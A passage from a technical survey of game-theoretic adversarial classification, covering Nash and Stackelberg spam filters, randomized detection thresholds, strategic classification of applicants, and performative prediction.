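There is therefore only one equilibrium if this product is positive for every two different points. That is the case if the matrix of derivatives of $g$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top Mv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. With one message and one feature, the matrix is

$$M=\ell''\begin{pmatrix}\tilde x^2&\tilde xw\\ \tilde xw&w^2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\rho_D&\ell_D'\\ \ell_A'&\rho_A\end{pmatrix}.$$

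Because the losses have equal second derivatives, the same factor $\ell''$ multiplies both rows of the left-hand matrix. For a vector $(p,q)$, this matrix contributes $\ell''(\tilde xp+wq)^2$, which is never negative. The right-hand matrix contributes $\rho_Dp^2+(\ell_D'+\ell_A')pq+\rho_Aq^2$, which is always positive if the penalties meet the condition that $\rho_D\rho_A$ exceeds the square of half the sum of the slopes.

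The players' shared interest in honest mail makes this condition stricter. A higher score on honest mail hurts both players, so the two slopes have the same sign, whereas for spam they have opposite signs and partly cancel. With the logistic losses described below, the sum of the slopes can approach 2 for honest mail but stays between −1 and 1 for spam.

The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness under weaker conditions, requiring mainly that one loss rise and the other fall as the score increases. Its proof split the matrix into parts and showed that their eigenvalues were positive. Kanzow pointed out that positive eigenvalues aren't enough when the matrices are not symmetric. The corrected theorem restricts the defender more. If altering messages takes little effort, $\rho_A$ is small and the defender has to penalize large weights more heavily. Brückner and colleagues call the requirement of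 equal second derivatives "a crucial restriction".

They also tested penalties too small to meet the condition, running their algorithms repeatedly from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and even when the product $\rho_D\rho_A$ was up to four times too small. With still smaller penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

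### Two filters for simultaneous play

Logistic regression is a standard method that turns a linear score into a probability. *Nash logistic regression* uses its loss for both players:

$$\ell_D(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz}),\qquad \ell_A(z)=\log(1+e^{z}).$$

Here $z$ is the score, and $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The sender's loss doesn't depend on $y$, because any sender, honest or not, loses when the filter blocks their message. If all messages count equally, $\rho_D\rho_A\ge1$ guarantees a unique equilibrium.

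The *Nash support vector machine* adapts the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that ignores training messages lying safely on the correct side of the boundary. The usual SVM loss has a kink, so it doesn't meet the smoothness condition. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a "trigonometric loss" that rounds off a similar kink over a width set by a parameter $s>0$:

$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & yz<-s\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi yz}{2s}\Big) & |yz|\le s\\[4pt] 0 & yz>s.\end{cases}$$

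The defender's loss is $\ell(z,y)$ and the sender's is $\ell(z,-1)$. With equal weights, the equilibrium is unique if $\rho_D\rho_A>1$.

Two algorithms were used to find the equilibrium. The first calculates how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own choice, and adds these amounts up. The total is zero only at an equilibrium, so the algorithm repeatedly moves both players part of the way towards their best responses until the total reaches zero. It needs few steps, but each involves solving several optimization problems, and training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter. The second algorithm follows the combined gradient $g$, and computes a trial point before each step to choose the direction. Each step takes little computation, but the algorithm often needs several thousand of them.

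### Three warnings about playing a Nash strategy

Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2011 that a Nash filter may be a poor choice in three situations:

- **The sender is irrational.** A spammer may accept a loss in order to hurt the defender, or may simply miscalculate. The defender can then do worse than with a worst-case filter.
- **The game has several equilibria.** If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination may be arbitrarily bad for either of them.
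- **The sender can probe the filter.** A spammer with a test account no longer has to choose without information about the defender's move.

Probing does less damage than the other two if the sender's costs are as the model assumes. The sender's equilibrium strategy is already the best response to the Nash filter, and the penalty for alterations makes that response unique, so a sender who discovers the filter's weights has no reason to change anything. In the one-message game, a sender who sees $w=1/2$ still chooses $\tilde x=1/2$. The defender loses only the chance to do better by choosing a filter with the sender's reaction in mind.

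### Solving the game when the filter commits first

The Stackelberg version makes the sender's optimal reply a constraint on the defender's problem:

$$\min_w\max_{\tilde x}\;J_D(w,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x\in\arg\min_{x'}J_A(w,x').$$

This is a *bilevel program*, an optimization problem with another inside it. The inner maximum applies the pessimistic rule for ties. Bilevel programs are NP-hard in general, even when every function in them is linear.

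Brückner and Scheffer simplified the problem by assuming that the sender's loss is convex and smooth and that the features can take any real value. The sender then has a unique best reply, so ties no longer matter. At that reply, the slope of the sender's cost is zero for each message:

$$c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'(w^\top\tilde x_i,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_A}{n}(\tilde x_i-x_i)=0.$$

The change $\tilde x_i-x_i$ must therefore be a multiple of $w$. If $\tilde x_i=x_i+t_iw$, the new score is $w^\top x_i+t_i\|w\|^2$, and a single number $t_i$ describes the sender's whole reply for that message. The two-level problem becomes one problem with $n$ equations as constraints:

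$$\min_{w,t}\;\sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w^\top x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_A}c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,y_i\big)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Standard software can find a local optimum, but the problem is generally not convex, so a better filter may exist. The assumption about the features is also unrealistic for words, because the sender's best reply may contain a fraction of a word.

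In the simplest case, the sender's loss equals the score, $\ell_A(z)=z$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. If all emails count equally, $t_i=-1/\rho_A$, so the sender shifts every email by $-w/\rho_A$ and lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$.

For example, let $w=(2,-1)$ and $\rho_A=10$. The sender shifts each message by (−0.2, +0.1), so a spam message with features (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1) and its score falls from 2 to 1.5. An ordinary SVM is trained toward scores of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for legitimate mail. Because the shift lowers every score by 0.5, the defender needs original scores of at least 1.5 for spam and at most −0.5 for legitimate mail to reach those targets. This gives an SVM with uneven margins, which other researchers had already proposed for classifying documents.

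For fixed weights, this sender cannot change how messages rank by score, so the defender could undo the shift by lowering the blocking threshold. The shift still gives the defender a reason to prefer small weights, because doubling $w$ doubles the original scores but quadruples the amount the sender subtracts.

A linear loss also makes honest senders alter their mail as much as spammers do. The logistic loss is more realistic. Its slope is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so a sender hardly changes a message that the filter would deliver anyway. When Brückner and Scheffer set $\rho_A$ to 4, the simulated sender added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6.

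### Results on real email

The 2011 and 2012 papers use the same four collections: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists with added spam, 108,178 private messages, and 75,496 from the public TREC 2007 collection. The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the remaining mail into 20 consecutive periods and scored the filters on each using the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

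The 2011 paper compares both orders of play against ordinary filters and a worst-case SVM from earlier work. Each cell in the table shows how often, over the 80 periods, the row's filter did significantly better than the column's and how often it did significantly worse.

| | SVM | Logistic regression | Worst-case SVM | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 72 : 0 | 72 : 0 | 40 : 6 | |
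| Stackelberg, logistic sender loss | 69 : 6 | 57 : 5 | 30 : 18 | 16 : 14 |
| Stackelberg, linear sender loss | 54 : 6 | 48 : 6 | 23 : 20 | 17 : 33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case sender | 50 : 8 | 29 : 0 | 10 : 39 | 2 : 57 |

The order of moves made little difference when the sender had a logistic loss, with 16 wins for the Stackelberg filter and 14 for the Nash filter. The Nash filter had the better record against ordinary filters and never lost to one. The defender's assumptions about the sender's goals mattered more, and the Stackelberg filter for a worst-case sender did worst of the four. The linear version lost to the Nash filter more often than it won, but was the fastest of the game-theoretic filters to train. It was slightly better than the logistic version on the provider's mail but worse on the mailing lists.

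The game-theoretic filters outperformed ordinary ones most clearly on the three collections that cover several years. On the TREC messages, which span only a few months, most methods performed about equally well. The game-theoretic filters' advantage also shrank as training data increased.

This experiment measures how well a filter trained on old mail copes with later changes, some of which were probably reactions to other filters. It cannot show which order of moves describes real spammers, because they had written all the messages before the researchers trained the filters and so could not have probed these filters and adapted.

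Brückner and colleagues therefore also simulated a sender who plays the Nash strategy. The table shows the average F-measure over 100 repetitions.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
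| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters in this table use logistic regression. On the mailing lists, preparing for the attack lowered performance by 0.003 if the attack never came and raised it by 0.018 if it did. On the provider's mail, preparing lowered performance by 0.033 without an attack and raised it by 0.013 with one, so it would help on average only if attacks were much more common than unaltered mail.

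The theory also assumes that both players know $\rho_A$, which sets how heavily the sender is penalized for altering messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the newest messages available for training, but its value barely affected accuracy on those messages, even though it mattered for later mail. They therefore fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM.

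### Faster solutions for squared losses

Later work on computing the Stackelberg filter has concentrated on a version where both players have squared losses. For each item, the defender wants the prediction to equal the true value $y_i$, while the person supplying the data wants it to equal some other value $z_i$. A wine producer, for instance, might want a higher quality rating than the wine deserves. The supplier minimizes

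$$(w^\top\tilde x_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

As before, the best reply moves the item along $w$. With $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$, the prediction after the change is

$$w^\top\tilde x_i=\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the producer wants. If the honest rating is 5, the producer wants 8 and $\alpha=1/2$, the prediction becomes $(5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8)/(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 6$. Larger weights increase $\alpha$ and bring the prediction closer to the rating the producer wants.

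Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to find the global optimum of this version, but their bisection method has to solve a series of large convex problems. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) reduced the series to a single convex problem. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) then found a change of variables that makes the problem much simpler. Let

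$$u=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad v=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Then $\|u\|^2+v^2=1$, and the defender's error becomes

$$\Big\|\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}Xu+\frac v2 z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the original items, and $y$ and $z$ now list all the true and desired values. The two-level game has become an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1.

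*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an algorithm that keeps two copies of the unknown vector $(u,v)$. Each step fits one copy to the data by solving a system of linear equations, rescales the other to length 1, and updates a correction that pulls the copies together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the algorithm factorizes it only once.

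On artificial data with 15,000 items and 30,000 features, where only one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, the new algorithm took 0.7 seconds on a laptop. The 2021 method took 342 seconds, and LTRSR, an iterative solver for the sphere problem, took 1.3 seconds. With 90,000 items, LTRSR was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the new algorithm. On data without zeros, the new algorithm was only about twice as fast as the 2021 method.

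Wei and colleagues' argument that their algorithm reaches the global optimum is incomplete. It relies on the fact that any limit point satisfies the first-order conditions for a global optimum, but on a sphere the worst point satisfies them too. The experiments are better evidence. On real data about wine, buildings and insurance, the algorithm's results differed from the known optimum by less than one part in 10,000.

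These fast methods work only for squared losses and linear predictors, so they don't cover the logistic sender loss that Brückner and Scheffer used for spam. Wei and colleagues leave other losses and nonlinear predictors to future work.

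## 2014–2021: Filters that randomize against a cost-conscious attacker

Brückner and Scheffer's filters always give the same message the same label. An attacker who knows such a filter can weaken an attack just enough to pass and keep the rest of its value. From 2014 on, several groups studied filters that block or inspect with some probability, so that a stronger attack carries a greater risk of being caught.

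*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný) uses the example of someone guessing passwords on a server. The attacker decides how many passwords to try per second, and the defender decides how many login attempts per second justify an investigation. If the threshold is fixed and known, the attacker guesses as fast as possible without triggering an investigation. Lowering the threshold means investigating more people who have simply forgotten their password.

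Let $D(t)$ be the probability that the defender's threshold lies below $t$. An attack of strength $t$ earns $r(t)$ if it goes unnoticed and costs the attacker $s$ if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is

$$(1-D(t))\,r(t)-D(t)\,s.$$

Suppose a strong attack earns the attacker 10 if it gets through, a weak one earns 4, and a caught attack loses 2. A lenient threshold misses both attacks, and a strict one catches only the strong attack. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability $q$, the strong attack earns $10-12q$ on average, which is less than the weak attack's 4 once $q$ exceeds 1/2. The attacker then prefers the weak attack. The defender therefore deters the strong attack but faces the strict threshold's extra false alarms only about half the time.

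Lisý and his coauthors computed equilibria for detectors from a real intrusion detection system, with a simulated attacker. When the defender committed first, randomizing among thresholds cut its expected loss by an average of 15 percent across 34 detectors, compared with the best fixed threshold. The average cut was 9 percent when the players moved simultaneously. In the examples they describe in detail, a defender that committed first mostly used a lenient threshold, but used strict ones often enough that the attacker chose an attack less than half as strong as it would have chosen against a fixed threshold. One of the strict thresholds, used 13.5 percent of the time, flagged almost 80 percent of harmless events.

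### Switching between two classifiers

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) considered a defender who has two separately trained classifiers and uses the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The classifiers disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. An attacker who observes many decisions and fits the best single classifier to them gets a copy of the one the defender uses more. This copy mispredicts a share $\Delta\min\{p,1-p\}$ of the decisions, which is largest when $p=1/2$.

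In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input that certainly fools one classifier and fools the other with probability $1-\Delta$. Aiming at the first classifier succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)\Delta$, and aiming at the second with probability $1-p\Delta$. The defender therefore solves

$$\min_{p}\max\{1-(1-p)\Delta,\;1-p\Delta\}.$$

The solution is $p=1/2$, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other, and the attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. Randomizing helps only a little when both classifiers are accurate. If each is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, they disagree on at most 10 percent, so the attack still succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. An attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers always succeeds.

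Vorobeychik and Li also trained pairs of spam filters on Enron email, giving each filter in a pair a different set of features. Tossing a coin to choose between the two made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew, because the filters agreed more often. Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier alone against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once.

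*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates learning from the decision to act, so the defender does not have to choose between finished classifiers. The defender first uses learning to estimate what attackers want, then chooses how likely it is to act on each possible input, within operational limits such as the number of messages staff can inspect. This second step is a linear program (its objective and constraints are all linear), but it is far too large to solve directly. The proposed method represents the probabilities compactly, using parities (whether an input contains an odd or even number of certain features). It also starts with few constraints and repeatedly adds one for the attacker's best response to the current solution.

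### A general-sum game with zero-sum best responses

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found a game in which the linear program becomes small. The defender faces an attacker with probability $p$ and a normal user otherwise. The attacker chooses an input $v$, such as a pattern of activity on a network, and the defender chooses a classifier $c$, where $c(v)=1$ means "attack". Normal users produce $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$. The payoffs are

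$$U^A(v,c)=R(v)-c_d\,\mathbf 1\{c(v)=1\},$$

$$U^D(v,c)=-U^A(v,c)-F(c),\qquad F(c)=\frac{(1-p)\,c_{fa}}{p}\sum_{u:\,c(u)=1}P_N(u).$$

The attacker collects the reward $R(v)$ even if detected, but detection subtracts $c_d$. This assumption fits a malicious app that makes money until the store removes it, but not a spam message that nobody sees if the filter blocks it. The term $F(c)$ is the cost of false alarms.

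The game is general-sum because the attacker doesn't care about false alarms. But the defender's loss from false alarms depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff raises the payoff of every attack by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The new game is zero-sum and has the same best responses, so it has the same equilibria. Because it is zero-sum, the equilibrium mixture guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff, and announcing the mixture in advance neither helps nor hurts. In the game studied by Lisý and his coauthors, the defender does gain by committing first, because the attacker's rewards and penalties don't mirror the defender's losses.

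With $n$ possible inputs there are $2^n$ classifiers, but the defender needs at most $n+1$ of them. Both payoffs depend on the defender's mixture only through $\pi(v)$, the probability that it flags $v$. If the attacker never uses an input that normal users do produce, flagging it causes only false alarms, so $\pi(v)=0$. The attacker must be indifferent between any two inputs $v$ and $v'$ that it does use:

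$$R(v)-c_d\,\pi(v)=R(v')-c_d\,\pi(v').$$

The input with the higher reward to the attacker must therefore have the higher probability of detection. The defender can produce any such pattern by drawing a random threshold and flagging every input whose reward reaches it. Inputs that normal users never produce need separate treatment, but the conclusion still holds.

### Three attack levels

Suppose attacks come in three levels with rewards 1, 2 and 3, and normal users' behavior matches these levels 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Let $p=0.2$, $c_d=4$ and $c_{fa}=2$, so flagging all normal users would cost $(0.8/0.2)\times 2=8$. The table shows the outcomes when the attacker knows the defender's fixed threshold.

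| Levels flagged | Attacker's best level | Attacker's payoff | False-alarm cost | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| All | 3 | −1 | 8 | 7 |

The best fixed threshold loses 2.8. To find the best mixture, let $b_i$ be the probability of flagging level $i$ and everything above it, and let $G$ be the most the attacker can earn. The defender solves

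$$\min\;G+8b_1+3.2b_2+0.8b_3$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad G\ge 1-4b_1,\quad G\ge 2-4(b_1+b_2),\quad G\ge 3-4(b_1+b_2+b_3),$$

where the $b_i$ are not negative and add up to at most 1. With no flagging, $G=3$. Lowering $G$ to 2 requires flagging level 3 a quarter of the time, which costs 0.2 in false alarms. Lowering it to 1 means flagging levels 2 and 3 a further quarter of the time, which costs 0.8. Both steps are worth taking because each reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. Going below 1 would mean flagging all three levels more often, at a cost of 2 for each unit, so the defender stops there.

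The defender therefore flags nothing half the time, level 3 alone a quarter of the time, and levels 2 and 3 a quarter of the time. The loss is 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2. To check that no mixture does better, multiply the three constraints by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and add them:

$$G\ge 2-4b_1-3.2b_2-0.8b_3.$$

The defender's total loss is then at least $2+4b_1$, which is never below 2. The multipliers are also the attacker's equilibrium probabilities for the three levels. The attacker uses level 2 three times as often as level 3, just as normal users do. This holds in general for inputs that the defender flags only some of the time, because the defender must be indifferent between flagging them and letting them pass:

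$$\alpha_v=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v),$$

where $\alpha_v$ is the probability that the attacker chooses $v$.

As with any randomized classifier, the attacker must not see which threshold was drawn. If the attacker saw it, the same mixture would lose 3.25 on average, more than the best fixed threshold. The calculation also assumes a penalty for getting caught, since an attacker who could retry without one would keep trying until the draw was lenient.

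Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a defender who adds a second feature to an intrusion detector. The defender gained most while the attacker didn't know about the new feature. Once both players knew, the defender was still better off than with one feature, but much of the gain was gone.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

These results assume a single type of attacker whose rewards the defender knows, but the defender can easily misjudge those rewards. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik found that evading a filter on Enron email was significantly easier than Lowd and Meek's measure suggested if the attacker could replace words with near-identical spellings.

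Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow several types of attacker, and the defender knows only how common each type is. A type-$i$ attacker gains $r_i(v)$ if undetected and loses $s_i(v)$ if detected, so a blocked attack may now earn nothing. The defender chooses a cap $G_i$ on each type's expected gain. To enforce the caps with as few false alarms as possible, the defender flags each input with probability

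$$\pi_G(v)=\max\left\{0,\;\max_i\frac{r_i(v)-G_i}{r_i(v)+s_i(v)}\right\}.$$

The defender can do this by drawing a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging every input with $\pi_G(v)\ge t$. The best caps again solve a linear program. Its size grows with the number of possible inputs, but Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can replace the full list of inputs with a sample of labeled data. The probability that the sample gives exactly optimal caps approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

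They illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172 percent were fraudulent. A simulated fraudster gains the transaction amount $A$ if undetected and nothing otherwise, so the formula becomes $\pi_G=1-G/A$ for amounts above $G$. If blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank 0.6 percent of its value, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90 percent of the time. This limits the fraudster's expected gain to about €70 on a transaction of any size. If blocking costs 7.4 percent, the bank flags the same payment only about 10 percent of the time. The example uses only transaction amounts, and it illustrates the equilibrium without showing how real fraudsters would respond.

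### Randomizing the weights of a filter

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added randomness to the simultaneous game of Brückner and his coauthors. The defender chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws the filter's weights from it, and the attacker does the same for the altered data. An equilibrium exists if each player's expected cost is continuous and is quasi-convex (has no separate valleys) in that player's own parameters. The conditions for a unique equilibrium again require a matrix of derivatives to be positive definite.

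Rota Bulò and colleagues report that their randomized classifiers achieved a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malware, even against attacks the researchers hadn't planned for. They attribute this to the attacker having to alter each attack more when unsure of the exact classifier.

However, the convex costs in the original game do not favor randomizing. In the one-message game, the defender's cost is $-w\tilde x+w^2/2$. Drawing $w$ at random instead of fixing it at its average adds half the variance of $w$ to this cost and leaves the sender's response unchanged, because the sender responds only to the average. More generally, if the defender's cost is convex in the weights, using the average weights is at least as good against any fixed distribution of attacks, so a defender free to choose any distribution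 would have no reason to randomize at equilibrium. Randomizing helps in the threshold games because the attacker's payoff drops suddenly at a fixed threshold, and a random threshold spreads that drop over a range of attack strengths.

### Beyond finite lists and single thresholds

The threshold results do not require a finite list of attacks. Lisý and colleagues give an example where attack strength $t$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the attacker gains $1+t$ from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one. To deter every attack, the probability that the threshold lies below $t$ must be at least $(1+t)/(2+t)$, which rises smoothly with $t$. With a finite set of thresholds, this probability can rise only in steps, so the defender raises more false alarms than necessary, and adding another threshold always helps. The loss from using a finite set is at most twice the largest change between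 neighboring thresholds in either the false-alarm cost or the missed-attack cost. Roussillon and Loiseau also extend their result to continuous inputs, provided the set of inputs is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical features).

The problem is harder to reduce to a few numbers when attackers have different options. In Dritsoula and her coauthors' game, every attacker can submit any input and all attackers rank the inputs the same way, so one ranking is enough. If each attacker instead had to start from a particular message or image and stay within its perturbation set, the 2021 model would need a separate type, with its own cap, for every original. The defender would then lose the compact description that made the problem easy to solve.

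## 2016–2026: People who adapt to a published decision rule

A loan applicant may open another credit card to raise a credit score, and a student may retake an admissions test. Both change a classifier's inputs because they know roughly how it works, though neither is attacking it. Each starts from their own record and will change it only if the favorable decision is worth more to them than the money and effort required. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modeled this as a game, and much of the later work starts from that model.

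### The published cutoff

They call the defender Jury and the applicant Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x)=1$ means that the rule accepts features $x$ and $f(x)=0$ that it rejects them. Contestant sees $f$ and can change $x$ into $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, which both players know. If acceptance is worth 1, Contestant's best response is

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\,[f(y)-c(x,y)].$$

A Contestant who would gain nothing by moving stays put. Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom $f(\Delta(x))$ equals $h(x)$, the correct decision on the original features. This is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, like Brückner and Scheffer's, but Jury's payoff is calculated over the whole population, not only the training sample.

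Suppose a bank scores applicants, and those above 70 repay their loans while the rest don't. Raising a score costs 0.5 per point, so an applicant will raise it by anything less than 2 points to get a loan worth 1. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 70, everyone who starts above 68 gets a loan. If it publishes 72, only those who start above 70 get one. The bank then makes no mistakes, but applicants who start between 70 and 72 have to pay to reach the cutoff for a loan they already deserved. Someone who starts at 70.5 pays 0.75.

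With many features, the defender first has to find out what to put a cutoff on. Hardt and colleagues solve this for *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same function, which assigns a value to each set of features, and an applicant's cost of moving to a set with a higher value is the difference between the two values. Only the accepted features with the lowest value then matter. If that value is $t$, the rule ends up accepting everyone whose original features have a value above $t-1$. Any rule, however complicated, therefore has the same effect as a cutoff on the value. The algorithm tries every cutoff that gives a different result on a labeled sample and keeps the one with the fewest errors after applicants have moved.

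For any margin ε and failure probability δ, this rule's accuracy is within ε of the best that any rule can achieve against strategic applicants, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in 1/ε and log(1/δ), no matter how complicated the correct decisions are. The best achievable accuracy may still be low, for instance if unqualified applicants can copy qualified ones without effort.

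Separable costs are a strong assumption because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. An applicant could trade a long credit history for a higher income at no cost, as long as the total cost assigned to the features didn't rise. Hardt and colleagues prove that without this assumption, even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, including when the defender knows the correct decision for everybody. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) reports that strategic behavior can also make even a very simple class of rules impossible to learn from examples.

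Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer loses by changing each attribute, such as removing a link to malware. Their classifier outperformed a standard SVM even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of their losses were quite inaccurate.

### How applicants differ from a worst-case attacker

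Costs produce something like a perturbation set, since each applicant in the bank example can profitably reach any score less than 2 points above their own. But the set depends on how much applicants stand to gain. If the loan were worth 2, they would raise their scores by up to 4 points, and the bank would have to publish a cutoff of 74.

Applicants' interests also partly agree with the bank's. A worst-case attacker who could shift any score by up to 2 points would push good applicants down as well as bad ones up, and any cutoff would misclassify everyone in a band at least 4 points wide. The bank avoids all these errors by publishing a cutoff of 72 because good applicants raise their own scores, as the bank wants.

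In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained to expect a worst-case attacker. They trained one on worst-case alterations of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It labeled 45.5 percent of test images correctly against a worst-case attacker, and an average of 69.9 percent against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label for each class. On unaltered images it reached 79.8 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for an ordinary classifier. They propose training only against opponents whose aims seem plausible. This generally gave better results against those opponents and on unaltered images, but it is risky if the defender misjudges what the opponents want.

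An applicant who earns a qualification may become a better borrower, but Hardt and colleagues assume that changing features never changes the correct decision. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), a rejected applicant can earn a credential for 0.6, inflate their income for 0.3 or misreport their assets for 0.2. Any of the three is enough for acceptance, which is worth 1. The lender also checks claims, and an applicant caught faking ends up with −1 instead of 1.

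If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, the risk adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the cost of each. Misreporting assets then costs 0.3 and is the cheapest option. If the lender detects 40 percent, the risk adds 0.8, both kinds of faking cost at least 1, and the same applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20 percent, where misreporting assets costs as much as the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checking more than necessary lowers total welfare, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that, because applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, a lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a social planner prefers frequent checks and mild penalties.

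### Retraining until the rule stops changing

A lender who doesn't know applicants' costs can simply retrain the model on recent data whenever behavior shifts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when this process settles down. In their framework, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$. This covers strategic applicants, and also predictions that change the outcome itself, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. For a loss $\ell$, they define two kinds of solution:

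$$\theta_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{opt}}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss once people have reacted to it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, match stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria in which the defender moves first.

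Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let the forecast for heads be $\tfrac12+\theta$ and the true probability be $0.7+0.2\,\theta$, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable forecast is 75 percent, and heads then comes up 75 percent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 percent, although heads then comes up only 77 percent of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the average squared error.

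The one-message spam game shows how retraining can fail. The sender answers a weight $w$ with the feature $1-w$, and the defender's best weight equals the feature, so retraining replaces $w$ with $1-w$. A defender who starts at 1 goes to 0, back to 1 and so on forever. If altering the message costs the sender twice as much, the reply becomes $1-w/2$. The weights are then 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, and they approach the stable value of 2/3. (The optimal weight is 1/2.)

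In general, convergence depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $s$ limits how much people react. If two models differ by a distance $d$, the data distributions they produce differ by at most $sd$, measured by the average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The loss must also curve upward in $\theta$ by at least $\gamma>0$ everywhere. If $s<\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

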